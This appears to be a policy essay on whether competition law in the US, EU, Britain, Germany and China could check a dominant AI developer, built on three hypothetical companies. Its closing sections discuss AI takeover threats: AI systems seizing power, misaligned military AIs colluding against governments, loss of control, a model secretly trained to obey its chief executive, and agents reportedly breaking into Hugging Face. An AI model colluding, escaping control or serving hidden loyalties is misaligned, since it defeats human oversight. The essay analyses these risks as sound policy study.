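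The sponsors' best chance of passing the proposal is probably the annual defence bill, but reports leave it unclear whether the bill includes it. NDTV Profit cites a person familiar with the matter who said the proposal had been added to the bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption earlier in the year, before negotiations over the legislation.

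The defence bill has moved slowly. The House passed its version, but in July the Senate fell short of the threshold for starting debate in a 50–46 vote, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. On December 1, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) still described the bill as a way to pass new technology measures. If the CATS Act doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House and Senate that Democrats won in November.

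## Do competition laws in Europe and China reach further?

An American enforcer can do little about a company that has a modest market share, has broken no law and isn't buying another company. European enforcers can treat a company with under half of a market as dominant, and can stop it from exploiting its customers as well as excluding its rivals. In Britain and Germany, they can also intervene in a market where nobody has broken the law. China went further still in 2020 and 2021, when it used competition law and other powers to weaken its most powerful technology company.

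### A dominant company's special responsibility

Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty forbids abuse of dominance, the European counterpart of monopolization. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), a company is dominant if it can behave "to an appreciable extent independently" of its competitors, customers and consumers. A market share of 50% or more over a long period is normally enough to show dominance. Dominance is unlikely below 40%, but still possible if customers depend on the company or its rivals face serious limits on their capacity.

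Being dominant is legal in the EU, as it is in the United States. But a dominant company has a "special responsibility" not to distort competition, and may have to give up practices that its smaller rivals are free to use. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, introduced this phrase in a 1983 case about Michelin tyres. The responsibility covers only competition, not the use of power in general. Still, an enforcer doesn't have to prove direct harm to consumers, according to Dechert's *‘Abuse Of Dominance’ Guidelines Adopted* (2026).

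Lawyers often trace this way of thinking to ordoliberalism, a school of economists and lawyers that began at the University of Freiburg in the 1930s. Its members had seen German cartels grow powerful under the Weimar Republic, and they feared both a state captured by private interests and one that ran the economy itself. Their views were much closer to Brandeis's than to Bork's. Walter Eucken, the school's best-known economist, wrote that governments should fight economic power itself and not just its abuse. The lawyer Franz Böhm thought competition was the most ingenious method in history for taking power away from those who hold it.

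Article 102 is milder than Eucken's advice, since it restrains a dominant company only when the company abuses its position. The legal scholar Pinar Akman read the records of the treaty negotiations and concluded that the drafters mainly wanted an efficient economy. Ordoliberal ideas probably had more influence on the officials and judges who later applied the article.

The difference from American law matters most for Version B and Version C. Version B has 35% of its market, so a US court would probably not call it a monopolist. But its deals with data-centre operators have left its rivals short of computing power, and such a capacity limit can make a company dominant even with a share below 40%. If the Commission established dominance, the exclusive deals would be hard to defend. National Law Review's *Brussels Regulatory Brief* (2026) reports that the Commission presumes that exclusive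 dealing by a dominant company distorts competition. Exclusive dealing typically requires customers to buy most of what they need from one supplier. Version B's contracts restrict its suppliers instead, but can shut out rivals just as effectively.

Version C is clearly dominant in the market for military AI. Article 102's list of abuses includes unfair trading conditions, and contracts that make the customer accept "supplementary obligations" unconnected with what it is buying. Version C's demand that the government drop a bill fits those words well. Courts have used the clause against companies that force customers to buy a second product, but none seems to have applied it to a political demand. *United Brands* (1978) is a helpful precedent on cutting off customers. The Court of Justice ruled against a banana supplier that had stopped serving a Danish distributor for taking part in a rival's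 advertising campaign, even though the supplier had only 40% to 45% of the market. An enforcer in Europe would at least have an argument against Version C's threat, which probably isn't monopolization in the US because it excludes no rival.

Enforcers have rarely used the rules on exploitation. Caffarra (2024), in *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies*, called exploitation a "missing tool" that existed in law but had no real case law. A month later the Commission fined Apple more than €1.8 billion for imposing unfair conditions that stopped music-streaming apps from telling iPhone users about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere. The case shows that the rules can be enforced, but it concerned the price of music subscriptions, not political or military power.

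Version A is still out of reach. Its 30% share is too low, and its customers can easily leave. Its position would look stronger if an enforcer measured it by research spending or patents instead of sales, as the Commission sometimes does. But she would still have to show an abuse, and the Commission accepts that a practice isn't abusive while it remains at the planning stage. Keeping the best model in-house wouldn't be an abuse either. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the Court of Justice distinguished platforms that a company opens to others from facilities it builds only for itself. A rival can demand access to a private facility only if the rival can't compete without it, and Version A's rivals already compete well without its best model.

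### Could security enter a case the way data protection did?

The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, ruled in 2019 that Meta, then called Facebook, had abused its dominance. Anyone who wanted to use Facebook had to let the company combine their Facebook data with data from Instagram, WhatsApp and other websites. The authority thought users hadn't given the free consent that the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, requires. Meta replied that a competition authority had no right to enforce the GDPR.

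In *Meta v. Bundeskartellamt* (July 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a competition authority examining an abuse of dominance may find that a company has broken the GDPR, but must take account of any decision or investigation by the data-protection authority (*Press Release No 113/23*, 2023). LexBlog adds that the finding must be necessary to establish the abuse. A breach can be a "vital clue" that a dominant company isn't competing normally, according to a phrase quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Competition Authorities May Assess GDPR Compliance in Abuse of Dominance Cases*, but the firm thought it unsettled whether a breach could be an abuse by itself.

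In its 2026 guidelines, the European Commission treats breaking another law as a strong sign of unfair competition, but only if the breach affects something companies compete on, such as price, choice, quality or innovation. Breaches of data protection law easily meet this condition, because digital companies compete for personal data and one that collects it illegally gets an advantage over competitors that follow the law.

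Enforcers could consider security in the same way, though only to a limited extent. The Commission treats a product's security and supply-chain resilience as part of its quality. Suppose Version B has become dominant and ignores the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. If it skips the assessments and releases new models months before rivals that comply, an enforcer could cite the breach as evidence that it won customers unfairly.

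She couldn't make the same argument about a cyberattack on a ministry, because it doesn't affect what customers pay or get. She also couldn't make it about a secret political campaign that broke election law, unless the company was campaigning for something that would hurt its rivals. European law is a little tougher than *Noerr* on that kind of campaign. In *AstraZeneca* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a drug company had abused its dominance by misleading patent offices to keep out generic competitors. But a court might well be more tolerant of misleading claims to a parliament, which, unlike a patent office, doesn't have to apply fixed rules to the facts it receives.

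One important judgment refers to democratic norms. In the Google Android case of 2022, the EU's General Court said that people's interest in having more than one source of information online was necessary for "plurality in a democratic society". The Commission cites the passage in a footnote to its guidelines. But Google was already liable for shutting out competing search engines, and the benefit to democracy was an extra reason to value competition, much as in *Northern Pacific*. An enforcer can use the judgment to explain why a case matters, but not to make up for a missing element of the legal test.

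Public-interest arguments may be more useful to the company in Europe. Dechert reports that under the new guidelines a dominant company can try to justify its conduct by its benefits for investment, resilience or sustainability, sometimes even outside the affected market. The US Supreme Court refused to consider such arguments from the engineers. But European judges also limit them. In 1991 the toolmaker Hilti argued that it had to keep other companies' nails out of its nail guns because they were unsafe. The court replied that public authorities, not a dominant company, should remove dangerous products from the market. Version B would get the same reply if it said its rivals were too careless to be trusted with computing power.

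A more basic obstacle is that EU institutions have little authority over national security, which the EU treaties make the "sole responsibility of each Member State". The Commission therefore couldn't use a threat to France as grounds for acting against the company in Version A. Another treaty article allows governments to depart from EU rules to protect essential security interests connected with arms production. In Version C, a government that depended on the company might use this exception to protect it from the Commission. Judges read the exception narrowly, so the government might not succeed, but the attempt would at least cause delay.

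This division makes sense because the 27 member states have different intelligence services and alliances, and few would want Brussels to decide what threatens them. But it leaves the Commission with strong powers over companies and no mandate to protect national security. National governments have that mandate, but each has a much smaller market to bargain with.

### Mergers and security in the EU

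The European Commission can block a merger that would significantly impede effective competition. In April 2026 it published draft new merger guidelines, their first complete revision in about two decades. It took comments until June 26 and planned to finish its review in the last quarter of the year (European Commission, 2026). Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul* reports that the EU's top competition official wanted to add more detail before then, including on how environmental resilience could help a merger win approval.

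The European Commission's draft merger guidelines still centre on market power, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Publishes Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* (2026). They treat security mainly as a reason to allow a merger, because the Commission may look favourably on deals that improve supply chains or defence readiness if they preserve competition. Mondaq's *Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* (2026) says such benefits count only within the existing test. Mondaq's *Proposed Merger Guidelines Signal An Evolution In EU Merger Control* adds that politicians can't overrule the Commission's decisions.

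Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, said the draft merger guidelines were meant to protect competitive markets without allowing "an accumulation of power that can be abused", according to Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Announces Wide-Ranging Reform of Merger Guidelines*. Eucken might have said the same, but the draft gives officials no separate test for power over a government. Andreas Mundt, who heads the Bundeskartellamt, told a conference in June that the draft was "the product of much political influence" and would give the Commission more flexibility, MLex (2026) reported. He has reason to worry, since the Commission can easily use flexibility to consider security to approve a national champion.

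The EU is better equipped than the US to deal with small acquisitions. The draft's "innovation shield" would protect many purchases of start-ups, but not those by the largest company in the market, so Version B would get no protection. In September 2026 the General Court also upheld the Commission's decision to stop the hotel-booking company Booking from buying the flight-booking company eTraveli. National Law Review notes that the merger would have added less than one percentage point to Booking's market share, but the Commission had shown that it would entrench Booking's dominance. If Version B were dominant, the Commission could use this ruling against a purchase that barely changed the American concentration index.

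European authorities are also more willing to treat an "acquihire" as a merger. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and licensed its technology. The Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) both concluded that this counted as a merger. The Commission then had to drop the matter because it lacked jurisdiction, and the CMA cleared the deal. But Version B would still have trouble arguing in Europe that it had only hired staff.

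Under Article 21(4) of the EU Merger Regulation, a national government can restrict or block a merger, even one the Commission has approved, to protect public security, media plurality or the soundness of financial companies. For any other public interest, the government first needs the Commission's agreement. France could therefore stop a foreign company from buying its leading AI laboratory, whatever the effect on prices.

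The Commission checks whether governments use this exception honestly. In 2021 Hungary cited its foreign investment rules to veto an Austrian insurer's purchase of the Hungarian business of Aegon, a Dutch competitor. The Commission ruled the veto unlawful in 2022 because it doubted that the purchase threatened any fundamental interest of society. Such outside review helps protect against the political abuse that American critics fear, and the US has nothing quite like it. But like American merger law, the exception doesn't cover Version A's own research.

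### The Digital Markets Act

Abuse cases are slow. The Bundeskartellamt ruled against Meta in 2019 but didn't close the case until October 2024. To avoid such delays, the EU passed the Digital Markets Act (DMA) in 2022, with rules that the largest online platforms, called gatekeepers, have to follow from the start. As Steptoe explains, officials identify gatekeepers by a company's turnover, market value and number of users, so they don't have to prove dominance.

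By April 2026 the European Commission had named seven gatekeepers for 23 services, according to its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google's parent company were on the list, but OpenAI and Anthropic were not. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* reports that generative AI isn't one of the Act's service categories and that the Commission decided not to propose adding it. The Act applies to AI when a gatekeeper builds it into a listed service such as a search engine. The Commission said it would consider whether some AI services count as virtual assistants, which are already a category.

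Much of the Commission's work on AI concerns access. It is deciding how Google must open Android to other companies' AI services, and it opened an antitrust case when Meta barred rival AI assistants from WhatsApp. In November 2025 it began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the Act. Rules for cloud services might help AI developers that depend on rented computing power, including Version B's rivals.

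The European Commission concludes that the Act has already made digital markets fairer, but it was judging its own work after only about two years. Caffarra called the Act "a fragile tool" in 2024 and doubted that a few changes could extend it to AI. That question doesn't matter for Version A, because officials identify gatekeepers partly by counting users and the in-house model has none. The company's public chatbot might have enough users, and the Commission could then regulate how the company treats data and rivals.

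### Investigating a market instead of a company

Britain's competition authorities have long been able to investigate a whole market without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. If the Competition and Markets Authority finds that some feature of the market harms competition, it can order changes, including the sale of a business. In 2009 its predecessor ordered the airport operator BAA, which hadn't broken any law, to sell three of its seven British airports. BAA had owned Heathrow, Gatwick and Stansted since the government privatized them together in 1987, and the authority thought separate owners would compete to build better airports. BAA sold the last of the three in 2013, six years after the investigation began.

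Germany adopted a similar power in 2023, in section 32f of its competition act. After studying a sector, the Bundeskartellamt can declare a significant and continuing malfunction of competition and order companies to fix it. As a last resort it can make a company sell assets, but only if the company is dominant or is one of the few the authority has designated as having "paramount significance for competition across markets". Caffarra thought Germany's flexible rules more promising for AI than Article 102. But they are still fairly untested. The authority opened its first section 32f case, on wholesale fuel prices, in March 2025.

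These powers would be very useful against Version B. An enforcer could order the developer to let data-centre operators serve other developers without first proving that it was dominant or that its contracts were illegal. In Version C, the enforcer could also study the market for military AI. It might find, for example, that security clearance takes so long that no second supplier can enter, in which case the government should also change its own rules.

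Under a no-fault rule, an enforcer wouldn't have to prove wrongdoing by Version A, but she would still have to find something wrong with competition. Version A's customers have good alternatives, so an investigation would probably conclude that the market works well. Its in-house lead would become relevant only once it began to leave rivals behind. Even then, a German enforcer might be too late, because section 32f generally requires a problem to have lasted or recurred over three years. If AI progress were ten times faster than today, Version A could make thirty years' worth of progress in that time.

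Britain also has a newer system, similar to the DMA, for technology companies. The CMA can give a company "strategic market status" for a digital activity in which it has substantial and entrenched market power, and then write rules for the company. Steptoe notes that Google and Apple have this status. When the CMA designated Google's search business in October 2025, it included the AI summaries in search results but left out the Gemini assistant. An unreleased model would be even further than Gemini from anything the CMA has designated.

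### British ministers and the public interest

British law allows ministers to intervene in some mergers for reasons other than competition. These reasons are financial stability, the ability to deal with a public health emergency, and media plurality and related concerns about news. A minister issues a notice, the CMA investigates and reports, and the minister then decides whether the merger is in the public interest.

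The 2018 decision on 21st Century Fox's bid for the broadcaster Sky is probably the closest any of these regimes has come to treating political power as a harm. Rupert Murdoch's family already controlled newspapers including The Sun and The Times. The European Commission had cleared the bid on competition grounds, but British ministers could still review its effect on media plurality. The CMA concluded that the deal would give the family too much control over news, and therefore too much influence over public opinion and politics. The minister was willing to allow the bid if Fox sold Sky News, but Comcast outbid Fox for Sky.

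This shows that an expert body can assess political influence without predicting a price increase. But the CMA could measure how many people got their news from each company. Measuring the influence of Version A's model would be much harder, particularly if the company used it on a few politicians instead of the general public. The CMA could also judge the Murdoch family's influence only because the family wanted to make an acquisition.

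An earlier Murdoch bid for Sky shows the danger of giving this decision to a politician. In 2010 undercover reporters recorded Vince Cable, the minister in charge, saying that he had "declared war" on Murdoch. The prime minister took the decision away from him. Ministers have also used the public interest to allow mergers that harm competition. During the 2008 financial crisis, the government made financial stability a public interest ground so that Lloyds could rescue another large bank, HBOS, despite the competition authority's objections.

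That change also shows how easily Britain could extend the system to AI. A minister can add a new public interest with Parliament's approval, and might add control over highly capable AI systems. The CMA would then have to consider more than the effect on customers if two of the four leading AI companies wanted to merge.

National security used to be on the same list, but since January 2022 it has had its own law, the National Security and Investment Act 2021. Buyers must notify the government before they acquire large stakes in companies in 17 sensitive areas, including AI. Ministers can block a deal, impose conditions or reverse it after completion, and they don't have to show any effect on competition. The law also covers technology, and the government first used it to prohibit a deal in July 2022, when it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to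 a Chinese company.

The separation lets security officials use secret intelligence without turning a competition case into a security case, as may have happened with HPE and Juniper in the US, and it keeps the CMA's decisions more predictable. But the security law also applies only when there is a transaction. Ministers could stop Version B from buying a British laboratory, or perhaps from licensing its technology as part of an acquihire, but they couldn't use the law to restrict a model that Version A had built itself.

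### China's campaign against Alibaba and Ant

China's government can act against a company without waiting for a merger or a market failure, as it did in 2020 and 2021. On October 24, 2020, Jack Ma, founder of the online retailer Alibaba, gave a speech in Shanghai that criticized China's financial regulators and compared the country's banks to pawnshops. His payments and lending company, Ant Group, was about to raise at least $34 billion in the largest share sale in history. Regulators summoned Ma on November 2, and the next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale, two days before trading was due to start.

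That decision had nothing to do with competition law. The exchange cited changes in financial regulation, and regulators had real concerns about Ant, which arranged huge numbers of loans but left most of the risk with banks. The Wall Street Journal reported that President Xi Jinping personally decided to stop the sale.

Next, on December 24, China's competition authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation, opened an investigation into Alibaba. Less than four months later it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, or 4% of its 2019 sales in China. It found that Alibaba had used its dominance in online retail to stop merchants from selling on competing sites. A European authority could have brought much the same case, and merchants had complained about the practice for years, but the speed and timing were unusual.

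Other agencies used other laws. Regulators opened a cybersecurity review of the ride-hailing company Didi in July 2021, days after it sold shares in New York, and later fined it 8 billion yuan for breaking data laws. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had asked Alibaba to sell its media businesses because they worried about its influence on public opinion. Party leaders described the overall aim as preventing the "disorderly expansion of capital". Ma largely disappeared from public view, and in January 2023 he gave up control of Ant, as his share of the voting rights fell from over half to about 6%.

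If the aim was to reduce a businessman's political influence, the campaign succeeded quickly. It also let merchants sell on several sites and helped Alibaba's competitors grow. But Alibaba's market value fell from more than $800 billion in October 2020 to less than $200 billion two years later. Ant, worth over $300 billion at its planned share price, valued itself at about $79 billion in 2023. China's strict Covid lockdowns and property crisis also contributed, as did American regulators' threats to remove Chinese companies from US stock exchanges. Still, investors had good reason to fear that a company could lose its business after one speech.

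The government seems to have decided it had gone too far. From 2023 it repeatedly promised to support private business, and in February 2025 Xi invited Ma and other entrepreneurs to a televised meeting. But it didn't give up control. A clause China added to its competition law in 2022 puts enforcement under the leadership of the Communist Party.

Of all these governments, China's would find it easiest to act against Version A. It could summon the company's executives, inspect the in-house model and stop the research, all without first having to define a market. It would find a way to deal with Version C too, unless the armed forces' dependence on the company made officials hesitate. But if officials took control of Version A's model, they could themselves use it for cyberattacks or to influence the public, and Chinese courts and voters would have little chance of stopping them. The ordoliberals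 wanted to disperse private power without handing it to the state, whereas the campaign against Ma moved power from a company to the Party.

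## Would an antitrust remedy reduce the firm's power in time?

Chinese regulators stopped Ant's share sale ten days after Jack Ma's speech. American antitrust cases take years, because the government has to prove a violation, argue about the remedy and then defend both on appeal. If an American enforcer wins such a case, the defendant will most likely be Version B, which bought small rivals and tied up computing power. The effect of the win will depend on how far ahead Version B is by then and what a judge can still change.

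### How long the big cases took

The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 over the deals that made its search engine the default on phones and browsers. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally kept a monopoly, and he chose remedies in September 2025. They took effect on February 3, 2026, and require Google to share some search data with competitors and license its search results to them. But MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported in May that Google hadn't yet had to hand over any data. A five-member technical committee still had to work out the licence terms and privacy safeguards.

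Both sides have appealed, and the appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). That is more than six years after the government sued.

The market changed a great deal during the Google search case. OpenAI released ChatGPT two years in, and by the remedies stage competition from AI companies had become a reason for leniency. Berin, Suzor and Cerione, in *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?*, quote Judge Mehta's view that these companies were better able to compete with Google than any traditional search developer had been in decades. He also had to predict how that competition would turn out, which he called "not exactly a judge's forte".

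The FTC's case against Meta has taken about as long and has so far achieved nothing. Regulators raised no objection when Meta bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, as Verdict's *US FTC pursues appeal in failed case against Meta's acquisitions* recounts. The FTC sued in December 2020 to make Meta sell both companies. In November 2025 a judge ruled that Meta didn't have a monopoly.

In its appeal, the FTC argues that the judge should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued, not when the case came to trial (Koenig 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). Meta replies that it has no monopoly now because it competes with TikTok and YouTube (Koenig, *Meta Tells DC Circ. To Reject FTC Appeal*). If the court sides with Meta on timing, an enforcer could lose a case because the firm's rivals caught up while she was preparing for trial. Version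 B could still be dangerous at that point, because its rivals could catch up with the models it sells while it pulled further ahead with the ones it keeps in-house.

| Case | Government sued | Result | Time until a remedy took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | January 1969 | Government dropped the case, January 1982 | No remedy |
| AT&T | November 1974 | Settlement, January 1982 | 9 years |
| Google search | October 2020 | Government won, August 2024 | 5 years |
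| Meta | December 2020 | FTC lost, November 2025 | No remedy so far |

IBM had about 70% of the computer market when the government sued to split it up. The government dropped the case after 13 years and nearly 1,000 witnesses. Its case against AT&T did end in a breakup. Bove (2023), in *Lina Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way*, cites a study that found the breakup led to a 19% increase in telecommunications patents between 1981 and 1990, after a decade in which they had been flat or falling.

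A lawsuit, or the threat of one, can also change a company's behaviour before a court rules. In December 1968, IBM knew it was under antitrust investigation and announced that it would start selling its software separately from its computers. The government sued a month later. Khan credits IBM's decision with creating "trillions of dollars of growth". Version B might similarly stop buying start-ups if it expected a lawsuit. But it would have less reason to worry if it expected to be out of the government's reach before the judgment, and it might put more effort into in-house research, where enforcers can see less.

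Microsoft's case was unusually quick. The government sued in May 1998, a judge ordered a breakup in June 2000, and an appeals court overturned the order a year later. Even so, the appeals court noted that six years had passed since the first disputed conduct, and that this seemed like "an eternity in the computer industry".

### Seven weeks at the top

AI companies now release many new leading models in the time courts take to decide one antitrust case. Models have spent a median of about seven weeks at the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. At that rate, more than forty would hold first place during a case as long as Google's.

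That median makes the companies' leads look shorter than they were. Epoch AI counts models, not companies, and in several of the 17 changes of leader between February 2024 and June 2026, one OpenAI model overtook another. Epoch AI's scores and release dates imply that OpenAI led for about seven months, from mid-April to mid-November 2025, with four models in a row. Epoch AI also counts a change of leader however small the improvement. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro passed Google's Gemini 3 Pro by only 1.3 points, well within the margin of error. The top score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so that gap equals about five weeks of progress.

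Still, no company has kept a large lead since the one OpenAI had with GPT-4. That's a decent argument for leaving AI leads alone, because Version B might well have lost its lead before a judge could order a remedy. The remedy could even hurt a company that was already struggling to keep up.

But in the scenario that worries Cotra, automated research lets one company pull away and the turnover stops. If AI progress were ten times faster than today, a six-year case would span sixty years of progress at the present rate. An enforcer can hardly justify a lawsuit over a two-month lead, but by the time the lead has lasted long enough to justify one, it may be too big for a lawsuit to affect. The enforcer therefore has a reason to challenge acquisitions and exclusive deals while the company's lead is still small, since showing that a merger may harm competition doesn't require proof of a lasting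 lead.

### Could a judge act sooner?

An enforcer can ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the case. The court considers whether the enforcer is likely to win, whether waiting would do harm that a later order couldn't repair, and how the injunction would affect the company and the public.

Enforcers often use these injunctions against mergers, and companies often abandon a deal when they lose. Judges can also decide quickly. In 2023 a judge took about four weeks to refuse the FTC's request to stop Microsoft from buying the games company Activision. If the enforcer had gone to court before Version B finished buying the start-ups, an injunction could have kept their researchers and ideas out of Version B's main laboratory.

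Injunctions are much rarer in monopolization cases, because the judge would have to change how a company does business before hearing all the evidence. In December 1997, during a dispute over an earlier settlement, a judge temporarily barred Microsoft from making computer manufacturers take its web browser with Windows 95. An appeals court overturned the order six months later.

Version B's contracts with data-centre operators might be a good candidate for an interim injunction. Without redesigning Version B's business, a judge could suspend the clauses that keep operators from serving other developers. The enforcer could also argue that the harm would be irreparable, because a rival that can't train its next model may lose the customers whose payments would have funded the one after. But the injunction wouldn't affect the models Version B had already trained.

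An enforcer couldn't get an injunction against Version A, because she would have to show that she was likely to win her case, and Version A hadn't broken any law. And if progress were ten times faster, even the four weeks of the Activision hearing would be long enough for about nine months of progress at today's pace.

### Breaking up a company whose models can be copied

Judges have recently been unwilling to order breakups. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or Android operating system. In September 2026, in a separate case about Google's advertising technology, Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to make the company sell its ad exchange and the software publishers use to sell advertising space. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* reports that she accepted most of the government's proposed rules on Google's conduct instead. In Microsoft's case, the appeals court wanted a clearer link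 between the company's illegal conduct and the power that a breakup would remove.

An enforcer could show that link more easily for Version B's acquisitions, since buying the start-ups was itself the violation. But by the time the enforcer won, Version B would probably have moved the start-ups' researchers into its own teams and used their ideas in its main model. A judge could still order it to sell the start-ups' names and patents, but that might not do much for competition.

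The judge could also split Version B itself into two companies. When the courts broke up Standard Oil, each refinery could go to only one successor. But a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are computer files, so both of Version B's successors could have a full copy. The day after the breakup, two companies could do what only one could do before. Each could still attack a ministry's network, but the ministry could buy its defences from the other, whose model would be as good as the attacker's.

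Version B's computing power, unlike its weights, would have to be divided. If each successor got half, each would probably progress more slowly than the original company. Two successors might also spend slightly less on lobbying in total than one company would, if Cowgill and colleagues' results on mergers hold in reverse. They could still lobby together for rules that suited both.

The judge would have less control over the staff. She can't make researchers work for a particular company, and if most of the best ones chose the same successor, that company could soon be far ahead again. She could stop one successor from recruiting the other's employees for a few years, but that would hold down their pay, a harm antitrust law normally tries to prevent. In AT&T's breakup, the company kept Bell Labs, its research laboratory, and the local telephone companies had to set up their own research organization.

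### Who gets access to the model

A judge could instead order Version B to let others use its best model. If Version B ran the model on its own computers and sold access over the internet, it could block dangerous requests and cut off customers who misused the model. But it could also give competitors slower service or watch what they did with the model, so somebody would have to supervise the firm for years.

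The judge could instead order Version B to hand over the model's weights. Neither Version B nor the judge could later withdraw the model. Anyone who received the weights could remove the safeguards, and thieves would have more places to steal them from. If four competitors got copies, Version B would no longer be the only company with that capability, but five companies could use it for an attack.

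That might be a good trade if the danger is cyberattacks. A defender with the same model can look for holes in its own software and fix them before an attacker finds them, as Anthropic's partners did with Claude Mythos Preview. It would be a worse trade if the model could design biological weapons, because a government can't repair people's immune systems the way a company repairs software.

Copying the weights would help most in Version C, assuming that the company had become the sole military supplier illegally. If the armed forces had a copy and could run it in their own data centres, the company couldn't switch the system off to get its way in a political dispute. But it could still withhold upgrades. If AI progressed ten times as fast as it does today, a six-month-old copy would be as outdated as a five-year-old one is now, so the armed forces would soon depend on the company again.

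The Google case gives some idea of how an access order works in practice. Google's competitors can use its search results for no more than 40% of their queries in the first year, and the share is supposed to fall over a five-year licence (Sharma, 2026, *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*). After that they need their own search technology. Sharma thinks the order could work if the prices are low and the data is recent, but Google and the government are still fighting over the details. In October, Google accused the government of seeking measures beyond what the court had imagined (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

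They also disagree about which companies should benefit. Google doesn't want AI developers to get the data, because they are "already succeeding as wildly as any technology in human history" and don't need its help. In November the technical committee told the judge that Google could share search results with AI companies while blocking "grounding", in which a chatbot bases its answers on those results (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*).

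European officials settled similar questions faster. The European Commission began specifying what search data Google must share under the Digital Markets Act in January 2026 and finished in July, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026). The detailed rules cover AI services that offer online search. But the comparison slightly overstates the Commission's speed, because Google had been under the general duty to share since March 2024 and has now appealed against the detailed rules as well.

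Current US law lets Version A refuse to sell its best model, so nobody could order it to give access. Cotra would change this by requiring companies to sell any model they use internally.

### Computing power and exclusive deals

An order to share computing power would slow Version B down more than an order to share its weights, because Version B would still have its weights after giving a competitor a copy, but would lose any chip time it gave up.

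Even so, sharing computing power wouldn't undo a lead. Suppose Version B starts six months ahead. With its extra computing power, it makes eighteen months of progress a year, measured at today's pace, while its rivals make twelve. Its lead grows by six months every year, so after a six-year case it is 42 months ahead. If the judge then divides the computing power so that all the companies progress at the same speed, the lead stays at 42 months.

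Rivals would probably close some of that gap on their own, because copying a discovery is easier than making one and staff who change jobs take know-how with them. By Epoch AI's measure, open-weight developers have stayed within an average of four months of the best closed models without court intervention. This would be less reassuring if Version B's discoveries came mostly from AI systems run in-house, since those systems wouldn't carry know-how to rivals as departing staff do.

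A ban on exclusive deals is the easiest of these remedies to order, because the company only has to stop doing something. Mehta banned them for Google's search engine and its AI products, as Verdict reports in *US government appeals remedy in Google search antitrust case*. He also limited default deals to one year but let Google keep paying for them. Sharma expects little from this, because the court accepted that nobody could outbid Google. Shortly after the final judgment, Apple agreed to build Google's Gemini model into its assistant Siri, in a deal worth billions of dollars. State enforcers have asked the appeals court to ban the payments too. They say Google can otherwise "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as Law360 reports in *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

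The same ban might work better against Version B. A phone has only one default search engine, so the highest bidder gets everything, but a data-centre operator can serve several developers at once. If its contract no longer forbids this, the operator has good reason to sell its spare capacity to Version B's rivals. Version B could still try to rent all the capacity, but that would cost much more than an exclusivity clause.

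Companies may also drop such terms before a court rules on them. Berin and colleagues report that ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in October 2025 over its exclusive deal to supply OpenAI's computing power. The subscribers said the deal had limited competition and raised subscription prices. Microsoft had already given up its exclusivity that January, keeping only a right of first refusal on new capacity. OpenAI needed more computing power than one supplier wanted to provide. The subscribers may still recover money, but the change they would most have wanted came through ordinary bargaining.

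### Closer rivals leave less time for safety

If one of these remedies works and three companies end up with models as good as Version B's, a government can choose among them, and none can easily coerce it alone. But Cotra points out that a tighter race leaves companies less slack for alignment and control, the work of making AI systems pursue the right goals and containing them if they don't. A company that is six months ahead can test a new model for three months and still release it first. If its nearest rival is three weeks behind, it would lose the lead by running the same tests.

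Cotra worries that a company could use its AI to take power, and also that AI systems could take power themselves. A remedy that reduces the first danger may increase the second. She also doubts that anyone could keep several companies at the same level precisely enough. The leading companies have asked for an antitrust waiver to slow down together, in an attempt to avoid choosing between the two dangers. The waiver would give them more time without requiring any of them to get far ahead.

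A defender of the remedy can reply that a single leader accountable to nobody would be worse. A lead gives a company time for safety work but no reason to do it. Version B could spend its six months extending its lead, or secretly training its model to obey the chief executive. Outsiders might never find out, because they would have no system good enough to inspect the model. Governments would also have only one company's word that the model was safe.

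This reply depends on competing systems checking one another, and Cotra gives a reason to doubt that they would. Developers are likely to train their systems in similar ways, so the systems may develop similar faults. She thinks badly misaligned American and Chinese military systems might even cooperate against both governments, despite having different goals.

More companies also means more chances for an accident. If each company had a 5% chance of losing control of its best system in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of four would do so is about 18.5%. If a single failure is enough for a catastrophe, four companies are more dangerous than one. But if the three that still control their systems can contain the fourth, a single company may be more dangerous, because nobody could contain its failure. Nobody knows how well such containment would work. OpenAI's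 agents broke into Hugging Face while several companies had comparable models. This suggests that close competition doesn't prevent a loss of control, but it is little evidence of whether rivals could contain a much more capable system.

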